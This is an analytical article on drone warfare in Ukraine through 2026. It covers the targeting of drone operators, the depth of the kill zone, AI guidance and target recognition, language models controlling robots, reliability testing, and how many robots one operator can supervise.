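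In spring 2026 Boris Rozhin, a Russian pro-war blogger, sorted Rubicon's published hits by type of target. By then the unit claimed more than 24,500 strikes. Drones and ground robots made up 36.7 per cent of the hits, vehicles about 21 per cent, communications and reconnaissance equipment 16.7 per cent, and fortified positions 15.8 per cent. Soldiers in the open made up only 6.6 per cent. Forsal, a Polish business site that reported the breakdown, warns that the totals are probably inflated.

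These figures show that Rubicon mostly publishes attacks on equipment, which fits a unit that tries to cut crews off from their drones as well as kill them. They do not show how many drone operators it has killed. An operator in a dugout would presumably fall under fortified positions, along with any infantry there.

Another Russian channel, with almost 300,000 followers, found the breakdown very worrying. It calculated that people made up between 22 and 30 per cent of the targets that Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting, depending on the period, and demanded that Russia urgently shift its effort towards killing soldiers. It argued that building a car or a tank is much easier than training an infantryman.

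The blogger was writing about infantry, but Ukrainian pilots say the same about themselves. "It's easy to replace a drone, but it's hard to replace a drone pilot," one told reporters, according to Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). One Ukrainian unit trains people to fly its heavy Vampire drone in five days, so the course itself may not be the difficulty. But experience takes longer to gain, and Ukraine is short of people. As the machines sent ahead of people become cheaper and more numerous, an enemy gains more by ignoring them and looking for their operators.

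### Ukraine hunts the hunters

Ukrainian forces use the same methods. They hit Rubicon's command posts and drone stores in August and November 2025, according to 24 Kanal, and targeted the unit itself during Operation Vivaldi in 2026. The Third Army Corps says it destroyed Rubicon's supplies, ammunition depots and launch sites, and killed experienced operators faster than Russia could replace them. Biletskyi said his corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). Rubicon's crews began to abandon positions and equipment under the corps's jamming and air defence, according to UNN's *They abandoned their positions and left their equipment behind*. The corps said Russia had withdrawn Rubicon from the sector by 18 September.

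This is the corps's own account, and Rubicon was already in trouble. Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* (2026) summarises an analysis of its problems by Lee and Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian marine. The centre lowered its recruitment standards to grow from about 1,450 people in spring 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Its commander was moved to a new drone brigade and took about 600 specialists along. Russia's wider drone force also competes for the same people. Ukrainian attacks therefore probably hastened a decline that had begun with expansion. Rubicon still exists, however. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in a day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*).

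Russia's second row as a whole also seems to be getting more dangerous. A Ukrainian project that encourages Russian soldiers to surrender has recorded 1,853 Russian drone operators killed or wounded between February 2022 and the start of 2026, with a rapid increase since 2024, OBOZ.UA reports. The project wants to discourage Russians from signing drone contracts, which recruiters advertise as a way to avoid assaults. Still, its count is probably too low, because operators moved to assault units before their deaths are often recorded as infantry. Part of the increase must come from the growing number of operators, which the count does not adjust for.

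### The kill zone pushes the second row back

Ukrainian estimates of the kill zone's reach have risen quickly. In August 2025 it extended up to 15 kilometres on either side of the front, according to Hindustan Times' *On Ukraine’s front lines the kill zone is getting deeper*. By June 2026 Sokolov put it at up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact. That month, Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi* quoted officials who put it at 20 to 40 kilometres, and up to 50 in places. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reported that a military spokesman gave a figure of 20 kilometres in September.

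The estimates vary partly because the zone has no clear edge. In 2025, soldiers regarded being spotted within two kilometres of the front as almost a death sentence. The risk fell with distance because small drones run out of battery or are stopped by jamming and gunfire. Some sources also measure the zone from the front line, while others measure its full width. But many drone crews are inside the zone by every estimate.

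Early in 2025, Russian artillery forced a team led by an artillery commander with the call sign Cartel to move back to a house eight kilometres from the front. By that summer there were too many drones there, so the team was building a bunker. Drone crews have moved back as well, which limits how far they can strike beyond the line. An FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometres, launched from 15 kilometres behind the line, can attack only the first five kilometres on the other side. Konrad Muzyka, who runs the Polish military analysis firm Rochan Consulting, told The Wall Street Journal that losses were forcing pilots to move back, while Russian drones flew ever deeper into the Ukrainian rear.

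Very few soldiers remain in front of the drone crews. In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), Lee says that Ukraine has fewer than ten infantrymen per mile in many places, and that they mainly report Russian movements to drone crews. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a podcast with Lee, reports that a forward line of drone teams has quietly replaced the forward line of troops. Commanders often tell the infantry to let Russians walk past and call in drones instead. If the drones miss, the next Ukrainians those Russians meet may well be a drone crew.

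Anyone wounded in the zone also has to get out of it. A brigade spokesman told NPR that one group took four hours to walk one kilometre, and that thermal cameras made the night even more dangerous than the day. The Cipher Brief reports evacuation times of 24 to 72 hours and describes a soldier who lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. Being a few kilometres further back lowers the chance of being hit, but does much less to help someone who is already wounded.

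### What it costs to hide or move a crew

A crew can set up its antenna some distance from its shelter and connect the two by cable, so that a Russian unit that locates the transmitter hits a mast instead of people. But somebody has to lay the cable, disguise the mast and go outside to replace it after a strike, and without spares the crew cannot fly. The 93rd Brigade battalion's week shows how quickly a unit can lose this equipment.

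A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link, so the enemy can neither jam it nor trace its signal. Molloy reports a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and later cases reached 40 to 50. The weight of the spool means the drone can carry less explosive and is less agile. Pilots have to fly slowly around trees to avoid snagging the cable, and in Kursk Ukrainian soldiers brought down slow Russian drones with shotguns. Cables also pile up near heavily contested towns and wrap around the running gear of vehicles. They do not hide the take-off or the lorry that brings the drones.

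Pilots change launch sites so that Russian units cannot learn their habits. But each move means crossing ground that Russian drones are watching, and experienced operators also advise staying put unless moving is necessary. These precautions take time and cut into sleep. Rubicon can change its teams every five hours, according to Aktuálně.cz, while Ukrainian crews are extremely exhausted.

The most promising way to protect pilots is to move them out of range and have them control the drones over the internet. Ukraine's Orion unit has tested flying Vampire drones over satellite internet from hundreds of kilometres away. In *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, an officer in the unit calls this effectively "100% protection" for the pilot. Engineers in another regiment, Skelia, built a cheaper system in about two months from a reprogrammed Wi-Fi router and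 a Starlink connection. It had flown more than a hundred successful missions by August 2026, InternetUA reports. In *We are launching new level of short-range air defense*, Fedorov said in April that more than ten manufacturers had fitted remote control to interceptor drones. A member of parliament, Marian Zablotskyi, says he flew one from about 2,000 kilometres away.

A hundred missions is small compared with the 710,000 that Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, flew in autumn 2026. The method also needs a fast and stable connection, often Starlink. Lee says Russia is making increasingly serious attempts to jam Starlink, and Rubicon already attacks the terminals on the ground.

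The larger problem is that only the pilot moves away from the front. As with ground robots, soldiers near the front still have to charge and load the machine, and they keep most of the risk the crew had before, although there may be fewer of them. Distance does not fully protect the pilot either. In May 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit the exhibition park outside Moscow where Rubicon has a main base or training centre.

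### Are drone crews safer than infantry?

Nobody has published figures that would answer this reliably. The best recent number comes from Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he disclosed the branch's deaths for the first time: 18 soldiers in September, 38 in October and 26 in November, or 82 in total.

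The branch made up 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's armed forces in June, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). If those forces number somewhat over 800,000, the branch has roughly 20,000 people, and about one in 250 died in three months. This is a low rate for units fighting along the whole front. But the branch includes staff, technicians and long-range drone crews who launch from deep in Ukraine, so the rate for crews near the front must be higher. The figure also leaves out the wounded and the many drone crews in ordinary brigades, which may have less equipment and worse shelters. Brovdi's earlier claim of a 1 per cent casualty rate in his unit, in Ukrainska Pravda's *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026), is even harder to use because it has no stated period.

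Muzyka's assessment from late 2025 seems to point the other way. He said that Ukrainian drone and logistics units were suffering greater losses than the front-line infantry, according to UNN's *Russians have an advantage in drone use*. But he was comparing numbers of casualties, and the infantry has so few people left that its total can be lower while each soldier's risk is higher. For example, if two of six infantrymen and four of the 24 drone operators and drivers behind them are hit, the second row has lost twice as many people, but each infantryman was twice as likely to be hit.

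The crews are probably safer per person, at least where they can stay underground and rotate. Infantrymen often spend three months or more in position, and some have spent over a year. But the difference may be smaller than the crews' distance from the front suggests, because the same weapon now threatens both groups. The head surgeon of the Ukrainian corps holding the Pokrovsk area told Lee that only about 2 per cent of its casualties came from small arms.

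### Does distance protect the mind?

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, two US military health researchers, compared the medical records from 2003 to 2011 of 709 American Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. After adjusting for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling in the two groups, even though the drone pilots flew from bases far from the war.

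In a survey of 1,084 American drone operators, published in 2014, the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Studies of troops returning from deployment had found rates of 10 to 18 per cent. Fighting from a distance therefore seems to do less harm than fighting on the ground, though it still does some. Medical records showed a rate below 1 per cent among drone operators, which suggests that many of those with symptoms never sought treatment. Post-traumatic stress rates also leave out much of the exhaustion that comes with long shifts.

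Neither result transfers easily to crews in dugouts near Pokrovsk. The American crews watched people die on a screen, but nobody was hunting them, and they could go home after work. Ukrainian crews near the front also watch people die on a screen, but they are being hunted. Ukrainian infantry have it worse in other ways, with a few hours of sleep a night and almost no daylight. Lee says Ukraine's military ombudsman has cited a study according to which soldiers lose much of their effectiveness, and some of their concern for their own survival, after 40 days at the front.

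Pilots who work over the internet from Kyiv or Lviv would be closer to the American case. But Russian missiles reach those cities too, and the soldiers these pilots see on their screens, waiting for food or a stretcher, are from their own army.

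## How much depends on progress in machine learning?

A drone pilot needs a link that carries video and commands, whether flying near Pokrovsk from Kyiv or from a dugout eight kilometres behind the trenches. When jamming cuts the link, the operator can send up a relay drone, unroll a cable or move closer, which means approaching the units that hunt operators. Software that steers or aims by itself is another option, because a machine that can finish its job without a link does not need its operator nearby.

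Progress in machine learning also makes it easier to leave the operator out. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how this happened with the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but those from October and November had none. Without a modem there is no signal to jam and no operator to hunt, but nobody can call the drone back.

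*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains how the radio links between pilots and drones fail. Small jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, so a pilot loses the drone in its last seconds of flight. Larger stations cover wide areas, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes disrupts Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings block radio waves even when nobody is jamming. Signals can also lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

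CSIS also separates "unmanned" from "autonomous", terms that Ukrainian officials often use interchangeably. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. By that definition, the Lyptsi attack of December 2024 was unmanned but not autonomous. The CSIS study, published in early 2025, concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, and Bondar said much the same at the time in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated this conclusion as if it were current, but that same month a new study by Bondar found that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U.

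### Steering to a locked target

Software can already steer a drone well to a target that a pilot has picked. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its module does this on an FPV drone. The pilot spots a moving lorry on the video feed and flips a switch, and a small computer on the drone takes over. One algorithm follows the lorry, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the lorry's outline. The module costs 50 to 100 dollars. VGI-9, a widely used rival, can also hold the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, so that the pilot can regain the link on the far side.

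According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, a crew needs nearly seven drones per hit on average, and at 75 per cent it needs 1.3. A crew that launches fewer drones spends less time outside its shelter. But CSIS does not say how many flights the figures cover. It also reports that very skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand, so the gain is largest for beginners. Soldiers learn to use such functions in half an hour to a day.

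A person still chooses the target, and the software may have very little information about what it is following. Bondar writes that Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone locks on to a moving object that stands out against its background but cannot tell a tank from a van. If the object passes behind another vehicle, the drone could presumably start following the wrong one. Russia seems to accept this limitation. It reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs around 50,000 dollars, at least ten times as much as a Molniya-2.

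The software that covers the last kilometre is cheap and both sides already use it, so moving the operator back depends less on future breakthroughs than people suggest in speeches about AI.

### Recognising targets

With target recognition, the software also proposes the target. It scans the picture for objects of interest, classifies them as vehicles, people or buildings, and tracks them. CSIS says the range at which this works has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and two in ideal conditions. ZIR, a Ukrainian module the size of a bar of soap, locks on from a kilometre away, and its maker lists infantry, lorries, tanks, civilian cars and minivans among the things it can identify. Its training images came from public sources.

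These figures give the distance at which the software can recognise something, but not how often it is wrong. The Decoder reports one of the few published error rates, a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones. But Zvook only has to report a sound to a shared map. Nobody has published a comparable figure for software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which would matter much more to the people on camera.

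The Russian V2U drone shows what can happen when nobody checks the software's choice of target. It carries a commercial Nvidia computer and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-recognition network. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Observers did not know what the drones had been programmed to look for, so it is hard to say whether the software malfunctioned or worked as intended. Bondar writes that Russia has kept developing and using the drone despite civilian casualties.

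### Driving across country

Navigation is easier in the air. Ukrainian long-range drones follow routes of more than a thousand waypoints by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, according to CSIS. The American firm Shield AI tested its V-BAT drone in Ukraine in 2024 against seven jammers at once. Ukrainian troops then launched it 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike.

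CSIS found that Ukrainian firms had hardly begun to use autonomous navigation in ground robots, although its potential was considerable, so tens of thousands of robot missions a month still depend mainly on people with controllers. One reason, Army researcher Ethan Stump explains in the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026), is that much commercial self-driving software assumes there are roads. Off-road, a robot has to judge whether grass hides a ditch and how deep a puddle is.

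DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has run trials called RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) to solve this. A team led by Byron Boots, whose firm Overland AI grew out of the University of Washington, won the initial rounds. Boots said in 2023 that the team had a working prototype at level 5 to 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which means roughly that it worked in realistic conditions but was unproven in operations. Overland AI showed its latest technology at a large Army experiment in 2025. The Army's account does not give the vehicles' speed or how often a person had to intervene, the two figures needed to judge how far back the operator could move.

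A person would still have to take over when the robot gets stuck, and decide whether the easiest route is also the one the enemy expects.

### Coordinating many machines

The evidence for swarms, groups of machines that divide work among themselves, is the thinnest. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarm software since 2021 and presented a large drone that would direct up to ten small ones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used it in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. On the Ukrainian side, CSIS found only small-scale experiments.

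The V2U may be the exception. Six or seven fly together at staggered heights, and when air defences destroy one, the others take evasive action and regroup. Each has distinctive marks painted on its wings, so Bondar suspects that the drones recognise each other by camera and need no radio. But Bondar's suspicion is an inference from images, and nobody has measured how well such recognition works. In Ukraine's current practice, people assign the targets and keep the drones out of each other's way.

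### Planning

In July 2026 the US Army tested COA-GPT, software that drafts and compares plans of action, at Fort Irwin in California. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says that the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The Army has published nothing comparable on the quality of the plans. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says that communicating intent clearly to machines is a major hurdle when many soldiers and systems are involved. The software therefore lets officers sketch on a shared map as well as type instructions.

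Mission planning involves a lot of work that machine learning could speed up. One operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone told CSIS that for each mission he receives a 15-to-20-page plan with minute-by-minute instructions from people he never meets. But most planners already work far from the front, so automating their work would do more to save staff and time than to protect people.

### What software does not fix

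A robot with perfect judgement would still run out of battery. Better software can choose a shorter route, but somebody has to recharge or swap the battery. It can also steer around the worst mud, but the robot can still get stuck, and it cannot make wheels climb stairs.

Borys Drozhak, co-founder of the Ukrainian robot maker Rovertech, told Channel 24 in June 2026 that full autonomy was still out of reach and that robots could hardly do without people to service and control them. He said one or two robots can sometimes hold a position that used to need a whole group, since they do not need food or water. But they have to drive back for maintenance, and others have to take their place.

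Handling objects is the hardest of these problems, and it explains why so many people still have to work near the front. Loading a machine gun, freeing a jammed belt or lifting a wounded soldier takes hands that can feel their way around many shapes. The hardware is improving. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity, and the average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese firm Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan. But it is much harder to build a robot that does a task hundreds of times a day for years than one that does it once, and harder still if the robot must work outdoors.

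### Can general-purpose models steer humanoid robots?

Until recently, engineers trained separate software for each kind of robot. In the autumn of 2026, large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, turned out to be good at steering robots too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by a robotics firm, combines many tests into one index. Relative ability on that index rose more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. Two language models now top the ranking, ahead of all the specialised software. On precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress for a year, the leader's odds improved 21-fold.

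Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is probably the most relevant test of machines that might take over a soldier's manual work. Nine models controlled a simulated Unitree humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested on each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

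Laurente-Ticong breaks down that score in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. When they got a box on to a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. A separate controller kept the robot balanced throughout. Anthropic also found that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, and do much better when they supervise a controller that engineers have trained.

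Long tasks are harder still, because one mistake spoils everything after it. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test from late November 2026 in which nine models controlled a simulated robot body. None of them completed any of the 16 full jobs, such as preparing a drink. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, managed 46 of 80 single steps when the testers set each one up in advance. It finished five of the 16 jobs when it controlled free-floating grippers instead of a body with arms of limited reach. So the models understood much of the work but had trouble with the body.

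Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. A humanoid that relied on such a model in combat would need a stable data link to a distant computer, and jamming would cut it off from its software, just as it cuts off a drone flown over the internet from its pilot. The delays may shrink, however. When engineers at Robocurve changed how Astra controlled a pair of real robot arms, without changing the model, the success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four.

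At the launch of his Army of Robots on 26 September 2026, Fedorov said that a humanoid would strike its first Russian soldier within six months, by late March 2027, and that robots and drones running on shared algorithms would take a Russian position without infantry within a year. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones* (2026) says that the humanoids would start with reloading machine guns, changing batteries and installing sensors. These are sensible choices because they are the chores that keep people beside the robots, but most of them need the kind of grasping that the simulated humanoid did worst.

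He could still meet the first deadline without any progress in machine learning. "Most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or follow set routines, an engineer said in The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*. A person could also make a humanoid fire a weapon by remote control. A humanoid that changes batteries in a wet trench every day for a month without anyone steering it would be a more useful sign of progress.

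### Why test results may not carry over to battle

Robots often fail in situations their makers did not anticipate. Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface, but one especially rough carpet tripped it up, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. In another company's warehouse simulation, people always went to the nearest robot, and the software did much worse when real people did not. Test scores also depend on the mix of tasks. Astra briefly led a test of 42 simulated tasks because enough of them rewarded general knowledge, although specialised software was better at precise movements.

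Cameras are also a weak point, because lenses at the front get muddy every day. In October 2026, testers ran a simulated trial of four leading models in which they added noise to the images or blocked part of the lens. All four lost points, one of them far more than the others, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

Target recognition software has to work against an enemy who tries to deceive it. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, fake guns and camouflage. CSIS names such decoys among the most pressing challenges for target recognition, but also says that good software recognises targets under disguises that fool human eyes. Both can be true at different times, because engineers retrain their models on new images from the front, and the other side then finds a disguise that the new version was not trained on.

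Even without an enemy, it takes a great many trials to show that a machine is reliable. Suppose that a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible with 95 per cent confidence, set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

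For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 31,000 missions in October, and at that pace a 1 per cent failure rate would mean over 300 failures a month. A manufacturer would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one in 10,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

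Most tests are far smaller. NVIDIA calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of 70 trials could have a true success rate between 80.5 and 95.9 per cent. By the same method, Astra's 61 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 51 to 71 per cent. That range accounts only for chance, not for the difference between a simulated kitchen and a trench.

The sum also assumes that the trials resemble the real task and that the machine stays the same. Neither assumption holds in war. An enemy looks for a situation in which the software fails and then repeats it, so a failure rate of 1 per cent in testing can become 50 per cent within a week. And each time the software is retrained to deal with a new decoy, it is strictly speaking a new system that needs another 300 trials. Armies can skip most of this testing for an expendable drone aimed at an empty lorry, but it is hard to see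 how they could responsibly do so for a robot that chooses between people.

### Will software direct the people in front?

In the second-row model, people are in charge at the back while machines work at the front. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that the reverse may happen. The title answers the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who called human-machine teams centaurs, which have a human head on an animal's body. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, so in a minotaur team software makes the decisions and people do the physical work.

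Calculation and chess, which people find difficult, proved easy to automate, while walking over rubble and picking up a cup proved very hard. "AI heads are still better than robot bodies", Sparrow and Henschke write. They think this has escaped notice because the military successes came in the air, where there is little to bump into and nothing to pick up. In land warfare, people have to move ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, while software increasingly finds and ranks the targets. If that continues, machines will replace officers more easily than they replace loaders.

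In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm decides where each product goes and holds the only record of its location, and workers fetch items as a handheld device directs. Sparrow and Henschke expect similar systems to direct workers in military stores, then artillery crews who load guns that software aims, and then infantry whose headsets mark threats for them. Soldiers would gradually come to treat the systems' advice as orders, even if nobody told them to obey it, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right and a soldier who ignores its advice puts others at risk.

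Sparrow and Henschke also think that commanders may have a duty to accept this arrangement if it saves their soldiers' lives, although they find it troubling that a machine could send people to their deaths. They admit that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is too neat, because a squad directed by software could still belong to a company under a human captain. Whether the team looks like a centaur or a minotaur therefore depends on where one draws its boundary.

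### Does cheaper prediction make judgement more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same advances. Georgia Tech's summary of their framework divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction of what the data mean, a judgement about which action fits the decision maker's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so people use more of it and need more of what goes with it, namely good data and clear judgement.

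Target recognition shows the difference between prediction and judgement. Software may predict with 95 per cent confidence that the object under some trees is a tank. If there is a farmhouse 20 metres away and a ceasefire may be about to start, whether 95 per cent is enough depends on what the army is trying to achieve and which mistakes it can accept. An army that gets a hundred such predictions an hour has to make many more of these judgements than one that gets three.

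In an earlier piece, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines may be able to replace people where the problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but they think such cases are rare in war. They also expect opponents to attack data and judgement directly, according to their abstract in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). A war that uses a lot of AI would then be slow, confusing and full of disputes instead of a rapid contest between robots.

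### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Sparrow and Henschke were right that people would still be needed for physical work. Soldiers near the Ukrainian front still load and service the robots by hand, and the simulated humanoid walked through the warehouse easily but could not do the laundry. The people who load those robots, however, mostly take instructions from other people, some of them in a command centre far away. Many of those left at the front now serve machines, so part of the reversal has already happened, but human operators still direct most of the machines.

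The premise that machines will master judgement long before dexterity looks weaker than it did in 2023. Playground finds that robot skill is now improving faster than coding, and expects that if the pace since September continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tests for humanoids admitted that he had wildly underestimated what simple grippers and cameras could do. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and trenches are harder to work in than laboratories, so people will probably keep doing the physical work at the front for some years. But the gap between machines' judgement and dexterity may close before armies can reorganise around it.

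If the gap in robots' physical skills closes, people will not necessarily be back in charge. Sparrow and Henschke warned that the software that robots need to cope with the physical world might also make AI better at strategy and command. Evidence from autumn 2026 partly supports this, since the models that now lead the robot rankings are the same general-purpose systems that write plans and code. Progress in robots' physical skills could thus make both the loader and the officer easier to replace.

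Good evidence also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay. COA-GPT drafts plans in seconds, and the difficulty has moved to telling it what the commander wants. Adversaries use decoys to attack the data, as the two predicted. Drone makers also like to say that people must stay. The German firm Quantum Systems does so in *Autonomy is not intelligence*, paid content in Business Reporter, but it sells systems for human operators and so has reason to say this.

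But their argument is about what an army needs to use predictions well, and an army may settle for using them badly. Sparrow and Henschke point out that in some places every tank or submarine is a legitimate target, so commanders can make the judgement once, in advance, and leave the rest to software. The V2U goes further, because it has no operator who could reconsider when civilians appear. For a commander who treats civilian deaths as a serious failure, a person who can stop an attack is more valuable than before. Russia had such a person connected by modem, or at least the means to have one, but its engineers removed the modem.

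## How many people does a force of machines need?

When Russian engineers removed the modem from the V2U drone, they also eliminated the pilot's work during flight. Most military machines still need human attention at least some of the time. The number of people an army needs to run them depends on how often they need help, how long each intervention takes, and how many people it takes to load, repair and move them.

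### The supervision ratio

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), gave researchers a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can run. They called this number the fan-out, and it is the same thing as the supervision ratio. It starts from the time a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it:

supervision ratio = (time alone + time of attention) / time of attention

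Suppose a ground robot drives for 120 seconds before it gets stuck or runs out of instructions, and the operator needs 30 seconds to set it going again. The ratio is (120 + 30) / 30 = 5, because the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of four other robots and get back to the first just as it stops. If better software lets each robot drive for 570 seconds, the ratio rises to (570 + 30) / 30 = 20. A better control panel can also raise it to 20 if it cuts each intervention to a little over six seconds, even though the robots still drive for only 120 seconds at a time.

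A robot that someone steers continuously can run unattended for almost no time, so the ratio of robots to operators is close to one. Most Ukrainian ground robots work this way.

The time alone depends on the ground as well as on the robot. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock, so more trees mean more stops. A trial in open country is therefore a poor guide to how many robots one soldier could run in a shelled wood. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can lengthen the time alone by slowing the robot down. That would be a mistake in the kill zone, where a slow vehicle gives drone pilots longer to find it.

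Operators who distrust a robot step in before they need to, which also lowers the number of robots per operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage by itself from the time its operator believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common versions of the fan-out formula both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the overestimate grew with the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate of it.

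### When several machines call at once

The figure of five holds only if the robots need help one at a time. Sometimes two or three will get stuck at once, and some will have to wait. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes models in which the operator deals with one request at a time while the others queue.

If the times for the five robots above vary at random around the same averages of 120 seconds of driving and 30 seconds of help, standard queueing theory predicts that on average about 3.2 robots are driving, 0.8 are getting help and one is waiting. The operator is effectively running four robots instead of five, and each call waits 37 seconds on average. The operator is still idle a fifth of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help. With 20 robots that can each drive for 570 seconds before needing help, between two and three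 are waiting on average.

An army could add a sixth robot and accept more waiting, but this would raise the number driving at any moment only from 3.2 to 3.5. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a similar result from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, in which the gains in a simulated search task tailed off after about eight robots per person. The order in which the operator answers calls also matters. In the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when the operator followed a better rule than first come, first served.

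Jamming worsens both halves of the formula, shortening the time alone if the robot loses its position and lengthening each intervention if pictures and commands arrive late. If the time alone falls from 120 to 60 seconds and each intervention takes 60 seconds instead of 30, the ratio drops from five to two. Jamming also stops many machines at the same moment, which the queue calculation above leaves out. If someone loses touch with all 20 of their robots and the link later returns, restarting them at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes, and the last robot would wait nine and a half minutes.

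The 30 seconds are likely to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each machine was doing. Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to regain their grasp of a task after an interruption. Very quiet periods are also a problem, because people who only watch become slow to step in.

The ratio also counts only the people at the controls at one time. If robots keep watch around the clock, each control post needs three operators working eight-hour shifts. A ratio of four robots to one operator then gives an army four robots for every three operators, not counting cover for leave or illness.

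### Can one person direct a hundred drones?

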